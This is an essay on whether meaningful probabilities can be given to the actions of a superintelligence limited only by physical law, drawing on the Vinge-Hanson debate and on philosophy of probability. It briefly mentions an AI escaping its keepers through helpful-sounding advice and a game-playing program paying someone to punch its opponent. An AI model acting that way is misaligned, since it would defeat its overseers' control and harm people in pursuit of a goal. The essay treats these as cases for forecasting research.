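# Assigning probabilities to the actions of a superintelligence limited only by physical law

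## The question and the concepts it needs

A superintelligence is an agent that chooses means to its ends far better than any human or human organisation. People who write about such agents often assume that only the laws of physics limit them, and that money, engineering difficulty and human opposition do not. The range of things such an agent could do is then enormous. This report asks whether anyone can say how probable it is that the agent would do one of those things rather than another, and whether the number would mean anything. The question is partly about the future of technology and partly about probability itself.

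The question took its present form in the 1990s, in a dispute over a claim by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event "the Singularity", a point at which people would have to discard their models of the world. In the same paper, he used the phrase "opaque wall across the future" to describe a problem for writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out concretely what technology might do. Vinge thought their most careful extrapolations now led to the unknowable in the near future, whereas earlier writers could place such things millions of years away.

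Vinge reasoned by analogy. Animals adapt roughly at the speed of natural selection, while humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations even faster would open a gap between themselves and humans as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. He also expected a strongly superhuman mind to differ from a human one in kind as well as speed, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand dog-years would probably not arrive at any human insight. These arguments give decent support to the view that people would miss a great deal, but much weaker support to the view that they could foresee nothing. Vinge himself made confident forecasts about such minds. For example, he had little doubt that one thinking a million times faster than its keepers would find some helpful-sounding advice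 that set it free.

### The exchange of 1998

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the idea. According to Hanson in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, thirteen sent comments and Vinge answered them. An open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. In his replies, Vinge remarked that people he had talked to before mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, while this group mostly objected to "unknowable".

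Michael Nielsen, a physicist, divided Vinge's position into three hypotheses. The "Dominant AI Hypothesis" was that within a few decades AIs would dominate every area of life on Earth in which human superiority had mattered. The "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis" was that nobody could make predictions beyond that point. The "Defeatist Hypothesis" was that new technologies would enable anything the laws of physics allow, so there was no point in trying to predict. Nielsen found the first hypothesis highly questionable, since very intelligent machines might occupy a niche that humans do not, and he found the other two far too pessimistic.

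The Defeatist Hypothesis is the one that concerns an agent bounded only by physics, and Nielsen disputed the step from its premise to its conclusion. Even if the premise is true, he argued, people still know rather little about what physics allows, and each limit they discover rules out some possibilities. His examples came from relativity, quantum mechanics and the theory of computation. Vinge had once proposed a close relative of the premise, that after the Singularity any goal a human could state and objectively measure would be attainable. He later conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that are not attainable. But ruling out some possibilities does not show which of the others are more likely, and Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions, given how hard it is to forecast the existing ones.

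Nielsen called the future predictable if we do not give equal probabilities to all the possible futures. Few predictions are as close to certain as the sunrise. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would. This definition is a good answer to someone who holds that nothing can be said about a world with superintelligence in it. But it is easy to satisfy, because it only requires a person to think one future slightly more likely than another, even for no reason.

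Hanson's own comment criticized Vinge's analogy with animals. Vinge had compared humans beside their successors to goldfish beside humans, as though no mind could understand one far more capable than itself. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. He argued that creatures with general language and a developed science of mind could understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. He thought their view of the future would fade gradually into a "fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than end at a sharp horizon. Vinge admitted that he had only intuitions against this, not a decisive argument.

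However, Nielsen pointed out that understanding a thing does not guarantee being able to predict it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the converse point that humans might be able to forecast much of how posthumans behave without ever grasping what a posthuman life feels like from inside. He forecast, for example, that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he suggested that someone who knew its values could predict much of the rest of its behavior.

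Bostrom also had a practical objection. Total unpredictability means that people cannot know what the world will be like after superintelligence. Anyone convinced of this would have no reason to try to make things go well, because they could not anticipate what any present act would lead to. This does not show that the future is predictable, since a sceptic could accept the consequence and stop trying. Vinge could not comfortably do so, because he had argued in his 1993 paper that humans are free to set the initial conditions and make the outcome less hostile than it might otherwise be.

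Vinge instead offered a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He called this version still very credible, though his intuition continued to favour the strong one. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found little to object to in the new wording and turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that it is hard to limit what humanity's descendants might achieve in a billion years, and that Vinge's radical step was to compress such progress into a few years. By the middle of the month Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, was ranking scenarios by likelihood, though he called the exercise foolish. He ranked a very abrupt takeoff from finely distributed computing first, followed by no Singularity at all because people never learn to manage complex software. The ranking concerned how superintelligence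 might arrive, not what it would then do. Three days later Vinge defended the word "singularity" on the ground that the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human.

### What a probability of this kind could be

If degrees of likelihood are admissible at all, it matters what they measure, and the mathematics does not settle this. In their elementary form, the axioms of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov require that P(A) ≥ 0 for every possibility A, that all the possibilities together have probability 1, and that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both happen. These rules constrain how probabilities relate to one another, but the only values they fix are 1 for the whole set of possibilities and 0 for the empty set.

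Probabilities need an interpretation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three broad concepts: the support that evidence gives a hypothesis, a person's degree of confidence, and a physical feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone thinks. Frequencies and chances are both candidates for the physical concept.

On the simplest frequency view, the probability of heads is the number of heads divided by the number of tosses. A fair coin tossed only once therefore has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, who identified probability with the limiting frequency in an endless series of trials, accepted that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. Critics reply that by his standard it has no meaning for a million people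 either, since a million is finite. The frequency also depends on which group is counted. A man's probability of reaching 80 may differ depending on whether he is counted as a non-smoker or as a philosophy professor.

The first superintelligence would be a single case, and no one knows which group it should be counted in. The group might be computer programs, states, or species that displaced other species. Someone could run the same program through the same test a thousand times and count what it did, but the resulting frequencies would describe only its behavior in that test.

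A physical chance, or propensity, is a tendency in the situation itself, and some philosophers apply the idea to single events. The usual example is a radium atom with an even chance of decaying within 1,600 years. Perhaps a superintelligence's actions have chances too. David Lewis held that determinism rules out chances between 0 and 1. If so, no action of a deterministic agent in a deterministic world has such a chance. Barry Loewer disagrees and derives such chances from a probability distribution over starting conditions, as statistical mechanics does. The dispute makes little difference to a forecaster. Physicists can state the chance for radium because a well-tested law covers vast numbers of atoms, but nobody has such a law for superintelligences.

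A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and it needs neither a series of trials nor a law. On the classic betting analysis, your credence in an event is p if you would buy or sell, for p units, a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The probability axioms then become conditions for avoiding a guaranteed loss. Suppose someone's credence is 0.4 that the home side will win a football match, 0.4 that the visitors will win, and 0.7 that one or the other will win. A bookmaker can sell this person the two separate bets for a total of 0.8 and buy the combined bet from them for 0.7. Whatever the result, including a draw, the payouts cancel and the bookmaker keeps 0.1.

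Credence is the only kind of probability readily available here, because anyone can have a credence about a superintelligence. But very little constrains it. Coherence alone permits wild opinions, as long as they obey the rules of probability. Lewis's "Principal Principle" says roughly that a person who knows the chance of an event should adopt it as their credence, but it gives no number where nobody knows the chance. Betting is also awkward when the stakes are large enough. Before the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, in which case he could not have collected the money.

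The remaining concept, evidential support, would suit the question best, because it too can apply to a single case and does not vary with the forecaster's temperament. Timothy Williamson defends the concept but declines to define it operationally, and some philosophers doubt that such probabilities exist. In practice, a forecaster who appeals to the evidence still has to report a credence and argue that the evidence favours it.

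### Risk and uncertainty

Economists call this predicament Knightian uncertainty, after a distinction drawn in Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not know this, generally because the situation is "in a high degree unique" and cannot be grouped with others. Later writers use "Knightian uncertainty" to mean that no single probability is justified.

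Frank Knight, writing about profit, argued that if a business knew every possible result of its ventures and the probability of each, it could spread the losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost, like rent. Someone forecasting the actions of a superintelligence limited only by physical law may lack a complete list of possibilities as well as their probabilities, because some of the possible actions may be ones nobody has thought of. Not having thought of a possibility is called unawareness, which differs from thinking of it and judging it unlikely.

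Knight wrote, however, that when only one instance is at issue, the difference between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty does not affect conduct. A person expresses an opinion as a number of successes in a given number of trials, and feels the same way about it as about any other probability. His work therefore does not show that probabilities for unique events are useless. He then qualified the point, because sensible people seldom treat a case as wholly isolated when gains and losses elsewhere may balance it, except when a decision stakes their whole fortune or their life. Many of the acts that people fear or hope for from a superintelligence would be decisions of that kind, with no later chance to recover.

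### Four ways for a forecast to be meaningful

The philosopher Wesley Salmon said that an interpretation of probability should follow the mathematical rules of probability, give values that people can in principle find out, and serve as a guide to life. Single forecasts need similar distinctions, because "meaningful" can refer to at least four properties, and a forecast may have some without the others. "A 30% chance of rain tomorrow" can illustrate each of them.

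A probability is well defined if it is clear what would count as the event happening and if the number is coherent with the probabilities of the alternatives. A 30% chance of rain, for example, could mean a 30% chance that the airport gauge collects at least 0.2 millimetres between one midnight and the next, which leaves 70% for anything less. Unless they share some understanding of the place, period and minimum amount, two people can agree on 30% and disagree the next evening about whether it rained. "The superintelligence will do something drastic" is much vaguer than "it will rain".

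A well-defined forecast may still tell people nothing they didn't already know. Suppose that rain falls on 30% of days in a certain town, and the local forecaster says 30% every day. The forecasts are well calibrated, because the stated probabilities match the frequencies. But they have no discrimination, because they don't separate wet days from dry ones, and anyone with the town's records could have produced them. For someone without records, the natural comparison is with ignorance, meaning equal odds on every outcome, and Nielsen's definition of predictability is of this kind. However, those odds depend on how the outcomes are divided. Equal odds on "rain" and "no rain" make rain 50% likely, but splitting rain into "drizzle" and "downpour" and giving all three outcomes equal odds makes it 67%. Whether a forecast departs from equal odds therefore depends on which outcomes someone chose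 to list.

Even a weather forecast is hard to check. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, neither rain nor sunshine would refute it. Testing the forecaster requires many days that received the same figure. If it rained on about 30 of 100 such days, the record is good, and if it rained on 70, something is wrong. A superintelligence's first decisive act would supply only one data point, and there might be nobody to record it. Knight allowed a partial substitute, grouping one person's judgments across different situations, assuming that the quality of someone's judgment is fairly stable. A person's good record on elections and wars would then make their forecast about superintelligence somewhat more credible, provided that the skill carries over to such a different subject.

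Whether a probability is useful for a decision depends on the options as well as the number. If getting wet is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20%. A forecast of 30% is enough to decide, and so is a rough belief that the chance is above 20%. For someone who will be indoors all day, even an exact forecast makes no difference. Bostrom's objection to total unpredictability relies on probabilities being meaningful in this sense. People deciding whether or how to build a superintelligence need some reason to think that one choice makes a good outcome more likely than another, and they could have that reason even if their probabilities were very rough.

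## Listing what physics would allow the agent to do

Assigning even rough probabilities requires a partition, a division of all the possibilities into cases that do not overlap and leave nothing out, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The six faces of a die provide an obvious partition. There is no obvious way to partition everything physics permits, because physical law limits the possible actions without sorting them into cases, and nobody has a list of them. A forecaster therefore has to choose how to divide the actions they can describe, and has to allow somehow for those they cannot.

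### Equal shares

Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a superintelligence's goals and wants to estimate how likely it is to leave the Earth alone. The natural first step is to apply the principle of indifference, which says that alternatives are equally probable if we know of no reason to expect one rather than another. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he did not favor it.

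If a forecaster gives equal probability to each option on a list, and the options are "uses the Earth" and "leaves it", the probability of leaving it is 1/2. Splitting the first option into "uses it mainly for matter" and "uses it mainly for energy" lowers that probability to 1/3, although the forecaster has learned nothing about the agent. Listing nine ways to use the Earth lowers it to 1/10. If the forecaster then splits "leaves it" into nine cases, each with a different reason, the probability returns to 1/2.

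The rain and drizzle example in the previous section raised the same problem, but a town's weather records could settle it, and no such records exist for a superintelligence. Terrence Fine, a critic of the principle, argued that anyone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is equally ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, so ignorance gives no reason to prefer one list to another.

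The principle of indifference works well enough in some cases. If a prize is behind one of three doors, a contestant should expect to find it one time in three. *Testing the Multiverse* (2017), a defence of Bayesian reasoning in cosmology, treats indifference as a special case of the rule that probabilities should reflect the size of the set of possibilities, with equal shares being right when this size is all we know. That defence is reasonable for the doors, because anyone can count them, but the options of a superintelligence have no size until someone chooses a way of counting them.

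Measuring the possibilities instead of counting them does not help, because the probabilities depend on which quantity is measured. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand published a family of paradoxes about continuous quantities, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen later gave a simple version. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long. Spreading the probability evenly over lengths gives a 1/2 chance that a cube's side is shorter than half a foot. Those same cubes have faces smaller than 1/4 of a square foot and volumes smaller than 1/8 of a cubic foot, so spreading the probability evenly over areas gives 1/4, and spreading it evenly over volumes gives 1/8.

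Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere has the same difficulty. Suppose someone knows only that the sphere's radius will be at most 1,000 light years on a certain date. The probability that the radius will be at most 500 light years is 1/2 if all radii are equally likely and 1/8 if all volumes are.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to save the principle of indifference by requiring that people assign the same probabilities whenever they have the same knowledge. If rewording a problem leaves it essentially unchanged, the probabilities must not change either, and sometimes only one assignment meets this requirement. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that Jaynes's solution fails and that the paradox refutes the principle as a general rule. Even if Jaynes was right about some problems in physics, his method works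 only for problems with known symmetries, and no one knows of a symmetry that would make the radius of a superintelligence's territory a better measure than the volume.

### Ranges with no upper limit

Some quantities have no known maximum, so a forecaster cannot assign equal probabilities to all their possible values. Suppose the forecaster asks in which year the agent will finish its largest project, and can name no latest year. The probabilities must add up to 1, but equal probabilities over infinitely many years add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is positive, so no uniform distribution exists.

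Philosophers call this the normalisability problem, and have mostly discussed it in connection with an argument for the existence of God. Certain physical constants must lie in a narrow range for life to exist, and the "fine-tuning argument" infers that a life-friendly universe was unlikely to arise by chance. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument*, replied that this inference fails. If a constant could have taken any value, every finite range, however wide, is a vanishing fraction of the whole. Pruss (2005), in *Fine- and coarse-tuning, normalizability, and probabilistic reasoning*, summarised their case that an argument based on a range from 1.000 to 1.001 is therefore no better than a seemingly absurd one based on a range from 0.001 to 10,000,000.

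Pruss accepted the seemingly absurd argument as rational and disputed the axiom of countable additivity, which extends the addition rule for probabilities to infinite sequences of cases. Without that axiom, each year can have probability zero while all the years together have probability 1. But any finite stretch of years then also has probability zero, so a forecaster who claims to know nothing would have to be certain that the project will outlast any date anyone names.

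The forecaster could also give up equal shares and assign probability 1/2 to the first century, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on, which add up to 1. Pruss (2019), in *A way forward on the normalizability problem for the Fine-Tuning Argument*, proposed a distribution over the real numbers that is uneven in this way but, in his view, natural. The forecaster still has to explain why the probability should halve every century and not every millennium.

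Physicists face this difficulty too. *Fine-tuning in the context of Bayesian theory testing* treats it as a general problem for testing any theory with free parameters, and *Uniform probability in cosmology* (Wenmackers, 2023) connects it with cosmologists' disagreement over how to spread probability over the "pocket universes" of inflation theory. Probabilities can sometimes still be used when a range has no limit. In the laboratory, enough measurements usually make the starting distribution unimportant. But a forecaster who has to give a number before the first superintelligence exists has no such measurements, so the answer depends largely on the choice of distribution.

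### Counting physical states

Physics seems to offer a better list, one that is finite and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words. In a given time, the agent can affect only the region that light can reach, and the Bekenstein bound implies that a region of finite size and energy has finitely many distinguishable states. A forecaster could therefore give every state the same weight.

Physicists use equal weights of this kind to describe an isolated system that has had long enough to settle down. With these weights, they predict thermal equilibrium, in which temperature and pressure have evened out, because far more microscopic arrangements look uniform than look like anything else. For example, if each of 100 gas molecules is equally likely to be in either half of a box, the probability that all of them are in the left half is 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. A bridge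 needs vastly more atoms in much more specific places, so the same method, applied to the atoms of the Earth's surface, would give almost no probability to even one bridge existing.

Giving every physically possible state equal weight would mislead a forecaster, because an agent steers towards the states it prefers. Very few arrangements of steel and stone are bridges, yet there are many bridges because people wanted to cross rivers. The number of other possible states matters only if they get in the agent's way. A superintelligence would be better at reaching the states it prefers than people are, so equal weights would be even more misleading. They may correctly describe the extremely distant future, when no agent has any usable energy left, but few people who ask what a superintelligence would do are asking about that period.

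A more careful version starts from the present, giving equal weight to every microscopic state that fits what people can observe and using the laws of physics to work out what follows from each. Bridges are no longer improbable, because the starting states contain engineers. Applying this to a superintelligence would require starting states that contain it, and states that look the same to an observer could contain agents with different goals. Nobody could carry out the calculation, and its result would depend on how many states go with each goal, which brings in the separate problems with counting arguments about goals.

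Physicists had to learn from experience which cases to count as equally likely. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If the particles are distinguishable, there are four arrangements, and weighting them equally gives a probability of 1/2 that both particles are in the same state. Swapping two photons does not produce a new arrangement, so photons have only three, and the probability is 2/3. Electrons cannot share a state, so for them it is zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one could have determined these differences *a priori*. There is no comparable experience with superintelligences.

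### "Something else"

All these methods assume that the forecaster can describe the possibilities. In a discussion published in 1962 and transcribed in *G.A. Barnard* (Mayo, 2014), the statistician George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to 1 only if they cover every hypothesis, and that scientists can never list every hypothesis that might explain their data. Leonard Savage answered that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else", an entry philosophers call the catch-all.

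Savage's example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Even a list of every temperature could be incomplete, because californium might turn to vapour without melting, soften gradually like glass, or do something nobody has imagined. Savage thought a scientist could still work out the probability of each temperature given that there is a melting point, and group every other possibility under "something else".

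Barnard's reply was to ask how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody can say, and the gap matters because of how people learn from evidence. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if H is true. The denominator, P(E), is the sum of the likelihoods of all the hypotheses, including "something else", each weighted by the hypothesis's probability.

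Suppose someone assigns a 45% probability to a superintelligence planning to build an enormous computer, 45% to its planning to launch a fleet of space probes, and 10% to its planning something else. They then see it taking the planet Mercury apart, which they consider 20% likely if it wants the computer and 10% likely if it wants the probes. If it would never dismantle Mercury for any other reason, the probability that it wants the computer rises to 67%. If it would certainly dismantle Mercury when planning "something else", the computer has a probability of 38% and "something else" has 43%. The computer is twice as likely as the probes in both cases, but the probability of either can't be calculated without an estimate of how likely "something else" is to involve dismantling Mercury.

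Dennis Lindley, another statistician in the discussion, accepted this. He said that all probabilities are conditional on something, and these are conditional on there being no new hypotheses. If somebody proposes one later, scientists can add it. Barnard objected that people can compare two such probabilities only if they are conditional on the same assumptions. A probability of one third given one list of hypotheses need not mean the same as one third given another. Lindley's answer works for a conditional bet, which is cancelled if the condition fails, but people deciding whether to build a superintelligence cannot cancel the decision if it does something that was not on their list.

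Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, show how badly neglecting a hypothesis can mislead someone. A food inspector assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all are positive, which is about three million times as likely in a careless kitchen as in a careful one. She then realizes that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive. Even if she had given contamination only a 1% chance before testing, and split the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen, contamination would now be about 60 times as likely as a careless kitchen.

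In their formal treatment, the catch-all means only that none of the explicit hypotheses is true. They represent it with a set of probability assignments rather than a single one. The philosopher Abner Shimony had already suggested not assigning the catch-all a probability. John Earman discussed assigning it one and "shaving off" a part for each new theory, but was dissatisfied, partly because later theories would receive smaller and smaller shares.

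One school denies the need for a catch-all. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) takes the hypotheses to be computer programs and calls the resulting class complete because it contains every reasonable hypothesis. Each hypothesis H begins with a weight of 2<sup>−K(H)</sup>, where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so a hypothesis that someone thinks of later receives the weight it should have had from the start. This answer is elegant in principle, but no procedure can compute K(H) for every hypothesis, and the value of K(H) depends on the programming language. A human forecaster would still have to think of a hypothesis before assigning it a weight.

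### When a new option turns up

Perhaps the forecaster can manage with an incomplete list and correct it later. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for doing so, which they named reverse Bayesianism. When people become aware of a new possibility, they should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. In the version given by Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, if A and B are incompatible basic propositions that both had positive probability before the discovery, then

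P(A) / P(B) = P<sup>+</sup>(A) / P<sup>+</sup>(B),

where P<sup>+</sup> is the probability afterwards.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a superintelligence will get most of its raw material either from the Earth (60%) or from the asteroids (40%). The forecaster then thinks of a third option, the Sun, and gives it 25%. The rule requires splitting the remaining 75% in the old ratio of 3 to 2, so the Earth gets 45% and the asteroids 30%. If the Sun had been given 50%, the Earth would have got 30% and the asteroids 20%. The rule does not determine how much probability a new option should get, so the absolute probability of every original option can change whenever the forecaster thinks of another.

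Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities need not stay the same. In one of their examples, you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something you had not thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to their simply being warm friends, and changing the ratio in this way does not seem irrational.

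The same could happen with the raw materials. Asteroids are appealing because their weak gravity makes material easy to carry away. Thinking about the Sun might lead the forecaster to realise that an advanced agent could lift material out of strong gravity more easily than they had assumed. The ratio of 3 to 2 between the Earth and the asteroids should then rise.

Defenders of the rule can say that in such cases the person first becomes aware of the option and keeps the old ratios, then learns something from it and changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing would prompt the change of mind in the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the process into stages, but because he thinks philosophers need an account of how awareness changes before they can formulate a rule like Karni and Vierø's. Schipper (2025) shows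 that someone who slightly doubts their original probabilities may appear to break the rule even while applying it to each of the distributions they consider possible. Karni and Vierø, with Valenzuela-Stookey (2020), later allowed discoveries to eliminate old possibilities as well as add new ones.

A forecaster does not need to settle this dispute. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratios stay the same when the new option is irrelevant to the comparison, and their opponents accept that the ratios may change when it is relevant. To rely on today's ratios, the forecaster would have to know that the options they haven't thought of are irrelevant, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

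### Why the catch-all is large here

Savage said his catch-all was workable provided you could tell yourself "in good faith" that it was rather improbable. That condition usually holds for the melting point of a metal. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes a specific reason to doubt that it holds for a superintelligence. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. It is strongly uncontainable when it also knows facts that they do not, and can use these to form plans they would not recognise as successful. Someone in the 11th century could have understood cooling a house by running river water over its surfaces, but would not have seen from a sketch of an air conditioner why it should work.

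In an ordinary scientific problem, the catch-all entry, "something else", contains whatever the scientists happened to miss. But a superintelligence searches for the best option it can find, and much more widely than the forecaster does. If better options exist beyond the forecaster's list, the agent will tend to find and use them, so "something else" could easily be the most probable entry.

The strength of this argument depends on the problem. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a page on the explanatory website where Yudkowsky published these ideas, restricts it to "rich" problems, in which more thinking keeps producing better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, and a human who knows the basic strategies can draw against a perfect player. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while the player is confined to the board. A program that could reach the internet might pay a bystander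 to punch its opponent. An agent limited only by physical law is not confined in this way, so a forecaster should expect most of its problems to be rich. People may already know the best solution to some problems, and the agent could not improve on those.

### Coarser lists

The same Arbital page describes creativity that goes outside "all but the most abstract boxes" people imagine, so very abstract categories are worth trying. For example, once someone has defined "a single planet", either the Earth will still be one a century from now or it won't. These two cases cover every plan the agent could devise, including those no human would understand.

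Some partitions include an entry for possibilities not yet identified. The statistician Sandy Zabell studied how to sample animals when some species are still unknown. A naturalist can give a probability to the next animal belonging to a new species without being able to describe that species, and *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) analyses beliefs of this kind about meeting a novel object. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call such an entry a subjective catch-all. It covers whatever people suspect they have left out, and they can use it without grasping all the ways the world might be. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base its probability on how often someone's list has proved incomplete in the past. A forecaster could count how often experts failed to foresee the methods of capable AI systems. That would give a rough probability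 for "a method not on my list", though the next agent might be much more surprising than earlier ones.

A forecast based on a coarse list of outcomes may miss what people care about most. For example, a planet that remains in one piece might be home to billions of people or a lifeless rock. The forecaster can choose a division that matters more to people, such as whether any humans are alive in a century, but this also groups very different futures together. Each further distinction makes the forecast more informative but gives the forecaster more to justify.

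The coarse cases also include methods nobody has thought of. Suppose engineers discover that no machine could dig up the Earth in less than ten thousand years. The agent is then less likely to take the planet apart by digging within a century. The probability that it destroys the planet by any means in that time also falls, but how far depends on how probable the other methods were, including the unknown ones.

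Finally, even if two cases cover every possibility, that is no reason to give each a probability of 1/2. Whether the Earth survives as a planet depends mostly on whether the agent's goals give it a reason to take the planet apart.

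## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Knowing an agent's goals can justify a confident forecast of the outcome, even when nobody can forecast the actions that lead to it. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you have never visited. You cannot tell which way the car will turn at the next junction, but you can be fairly sure it will reach the airport, because your friend wants to get you there and knows the way. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this combination of uncertainty about actions and confidence about their outcome when the agent is smarter than the forecaster.

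According to Vinge's principle, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Vinge, a novelist, had met this problem when he tried to write a story about a being of amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody else could write it either. The usual illustration of the principle is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they cannot have known its moves in advance, although they knew it would try to win.

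The principle assumes that the forecaster has no machine to help. A comment on the Arbital page points out that a person could work out Deep Blue's exact moves by following its program with pencil and paper. But Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need about six years to reproduce one second of its search.

### A proof and what it leaves open

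*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the principle into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

In chess, anyone who can predict a move can also play it, so predicting a player's decisions is enough to match them. This inference is less reliable for actions that people can describe but not perform. A forecaster might correctly predict that a superintelligence will cure a certain disease with a new drug without knowing which drug. The proof therefore applies only to predictions detailed enough to copy.

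It also applies only to someone who predicts every decision correctly. A person who could predict nine in ten need not be the agent's equal, since the one they missed might be the one that mattered. Yampolskiy accordingly concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions, even knowing the final goals. He grants that statistical forecasts can still do better than random guessing, but thinks they are especially limited for a superintelligence in an unfamiliar domain.

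A forecaster who gives an action a probability of 30% doesn't claim to be precise and consistent, so the proof doesn't count against the forecast. But even when predictions of single actions are accurate, the chance of getting them all right falls quickly as a plan gets longer. If someone predicts each of a player's moves with 99% accuracy, and the errors are independent, they will get all 40 moves of a game right about 67% of the time. At 90% accuracy, they will do so about 1.5% of the time.

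Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a certain property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any program will ever print the number 7. Someone could take a program, suppress its normal output, and add an instruction to print 7 when it finishes. The altered program would print 7 only if the original stops, so the checker would reveal which programs stop. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine this for every program.

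Unlike Vinge's principle, Rice's theorem does not depend on who is smarter, so even a superintelligence could not build the checker. But the theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for every program. Anyone can see that the one-line program "print 7" will print 7, and engineers can write programs they are able to analyse. The theorem also relies on programs that may run forever. Running a program for an hour is enough to find out whether it prints 7 within an hour. And someone can still have good grounds for thinking that a program is 90% likely to print 7.

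A coarser description can also make a process easier to predict. Stephen Wolfram argued that some processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out exactly what they will do is to run them. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. They found that some irreducible automata become predictable when the description leaves out small-scale details.

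### The randomised Kasparov

A calibrated forecast of a better player's moves is easy to produce but may be worthless. Yudkowsky imagines a position in which Kasparov has 37 legal moves. Someone who knows nothing about chess strategy can give each of them a probability of 1/37. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 37 moves will happen, but it has no discrimination, meaning that it rates no move as likelier than another. If one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, the forecast's uncertainty is log<sub>2</sub> 37, or about 5.2 bits, which is the maximum for 37 moves.

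A weak player can do better than this by giving low probabilities to obviously terrible moves. Yudkowsky then imagines a computer that picks each move at random, using the weak player's probabilities for Kasparov's move. If the weak player thinks Kasparov is 10% likely to advance a certain pawn, the computer advances that pawn 10% of the time. In any position, the weak player therefore assigns the same probabilities to the computer's next move as to Kasparov's.

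Yet the weak player should expect to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov. Sooner or later the computer will make one of the terrible moves that the forecast gave a low probability. Kasparov also makes moves that the weak player considered unlikely, but usually because they are better than they looked, so a surprising move from him usually means the weak player is more likely to lose.

According to the rules of probability, this combination of beliefs should be impossible. The probability of a whole sequence of moves is

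P(m<sub>1</sub>, m<sub>2</sub>, …, m<sub>n</sub>) = P(m<sub>1</sub>) × P(m<sub>2</sub> | m<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(m<sub>n</sub> | m<sub>1</sub>, …, m<sub>n−1</sub>),

and adding up the probabilities of all the games that the opponent wins gives the probability that the opponent wins. If the weak player has the same probabilities for both opponents' moves in every position, and would play the same way against both, the totals must also be the same. But there are far too many possible games for anyone to do this sum.

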